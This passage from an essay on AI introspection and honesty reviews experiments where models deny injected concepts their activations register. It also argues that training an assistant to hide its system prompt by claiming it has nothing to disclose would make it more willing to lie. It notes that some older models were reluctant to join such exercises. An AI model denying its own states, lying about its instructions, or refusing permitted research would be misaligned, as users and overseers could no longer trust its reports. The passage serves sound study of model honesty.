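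A model may also deny a state that its activations reveal. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model normally denied in its replies that anything had happened. But when the researchers translated the activations of its intermediate layers into word predictions, they found clear signs of detection, which weakened in the last layers. After they added a document to the prompt arguing that AI introspection is possible, sensitivity to injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model's answers also carried more information about which of nine concepts had been injected, rising from 0.61 to 1.05 bits out of a possible 3.17, so the document did more than make the model say "yes" more often.

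One explanation is that the network models the Assistant as a system that can't introspect, and the document changes that. If so, the network has information about itself that its character denies, as in the spokesperson example. The document might instead have helped the model use the information, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Lindsey's results also suggest that training affects what models will report. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in the exercises, and versions trained to avoid refusals did better.

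*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes further work on both sides. Rivera and Africa gave a model a little extra training and raised its detection rate to as much as 95.5%, with no false alarms. The model then named 71.2% of concepts it hadn't seen in that training. Lederman and Mahowald reproduced the detection result in open models but examined a less impressive explanation, that an injected concept changes which words the model expects, and the model may report that something is wrong only because the text now looks improbable.

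All of these experiments concern planted concepts, which differ from doubt about a fact. G. and Lindsey looked for something closer to such doubt. They found that Llama's activations encode the entropy of its next-token prediction, but pushing the activations along that pattern barely changed the entropy. A model can therefore contain a readable record of its entropy that has little effect on its behaviour. Even if the model reported that record perfectly, it would be reporting the output entropy, which combines uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the author and the wording.

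### "I don't know" and "I can't say"

A company may place instructions, called a system prompt, before a conversation and include a request to keep them secret. Marks and colleagues consider two ways to train an assistant for this case. It could reply as if it had nothing to disclose, or reply that it can't disclose the instructions. Both replies keep the secret, but the first is untrue. If training on a reply makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it, then training on the first makes the Assistant more willing to lie. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend the second. The increased willingness to lie is a prediction from their theory, and the best support for it is indirect, from experiments such as one in which training on insecure code made a model broadly harmful.

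The same reasoning applies to training an assistant to admit ignorance. Suppose the demonstrations include "I don't know" as a reply to questions that the network can answer. The network could infer that the Assistant is lying, or that the Assistant is a sincere person who knows less. The second inference isn't available when the Assistant claims not to know its system prompt, because the instructions are in the conversation. For ordinary facts, the second inference may be the more natural one, and it would produce an assistant that is sincere but withholds answers that the network could give.

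A developer can avoid both results by demonstrating "I don't know" only where the network lacks the fact. Sampling several answers and picking the questions on which they disagree is a simple way to find such questions, but with a base model it would select case A along with case B, which would teach the Assistant to deny knowing the capital of Australia. Sampling again with a prompt that strongly implies that a careful expert is writing would help separate the two cases, because the answers should then agree in case A and still disagree in case B.
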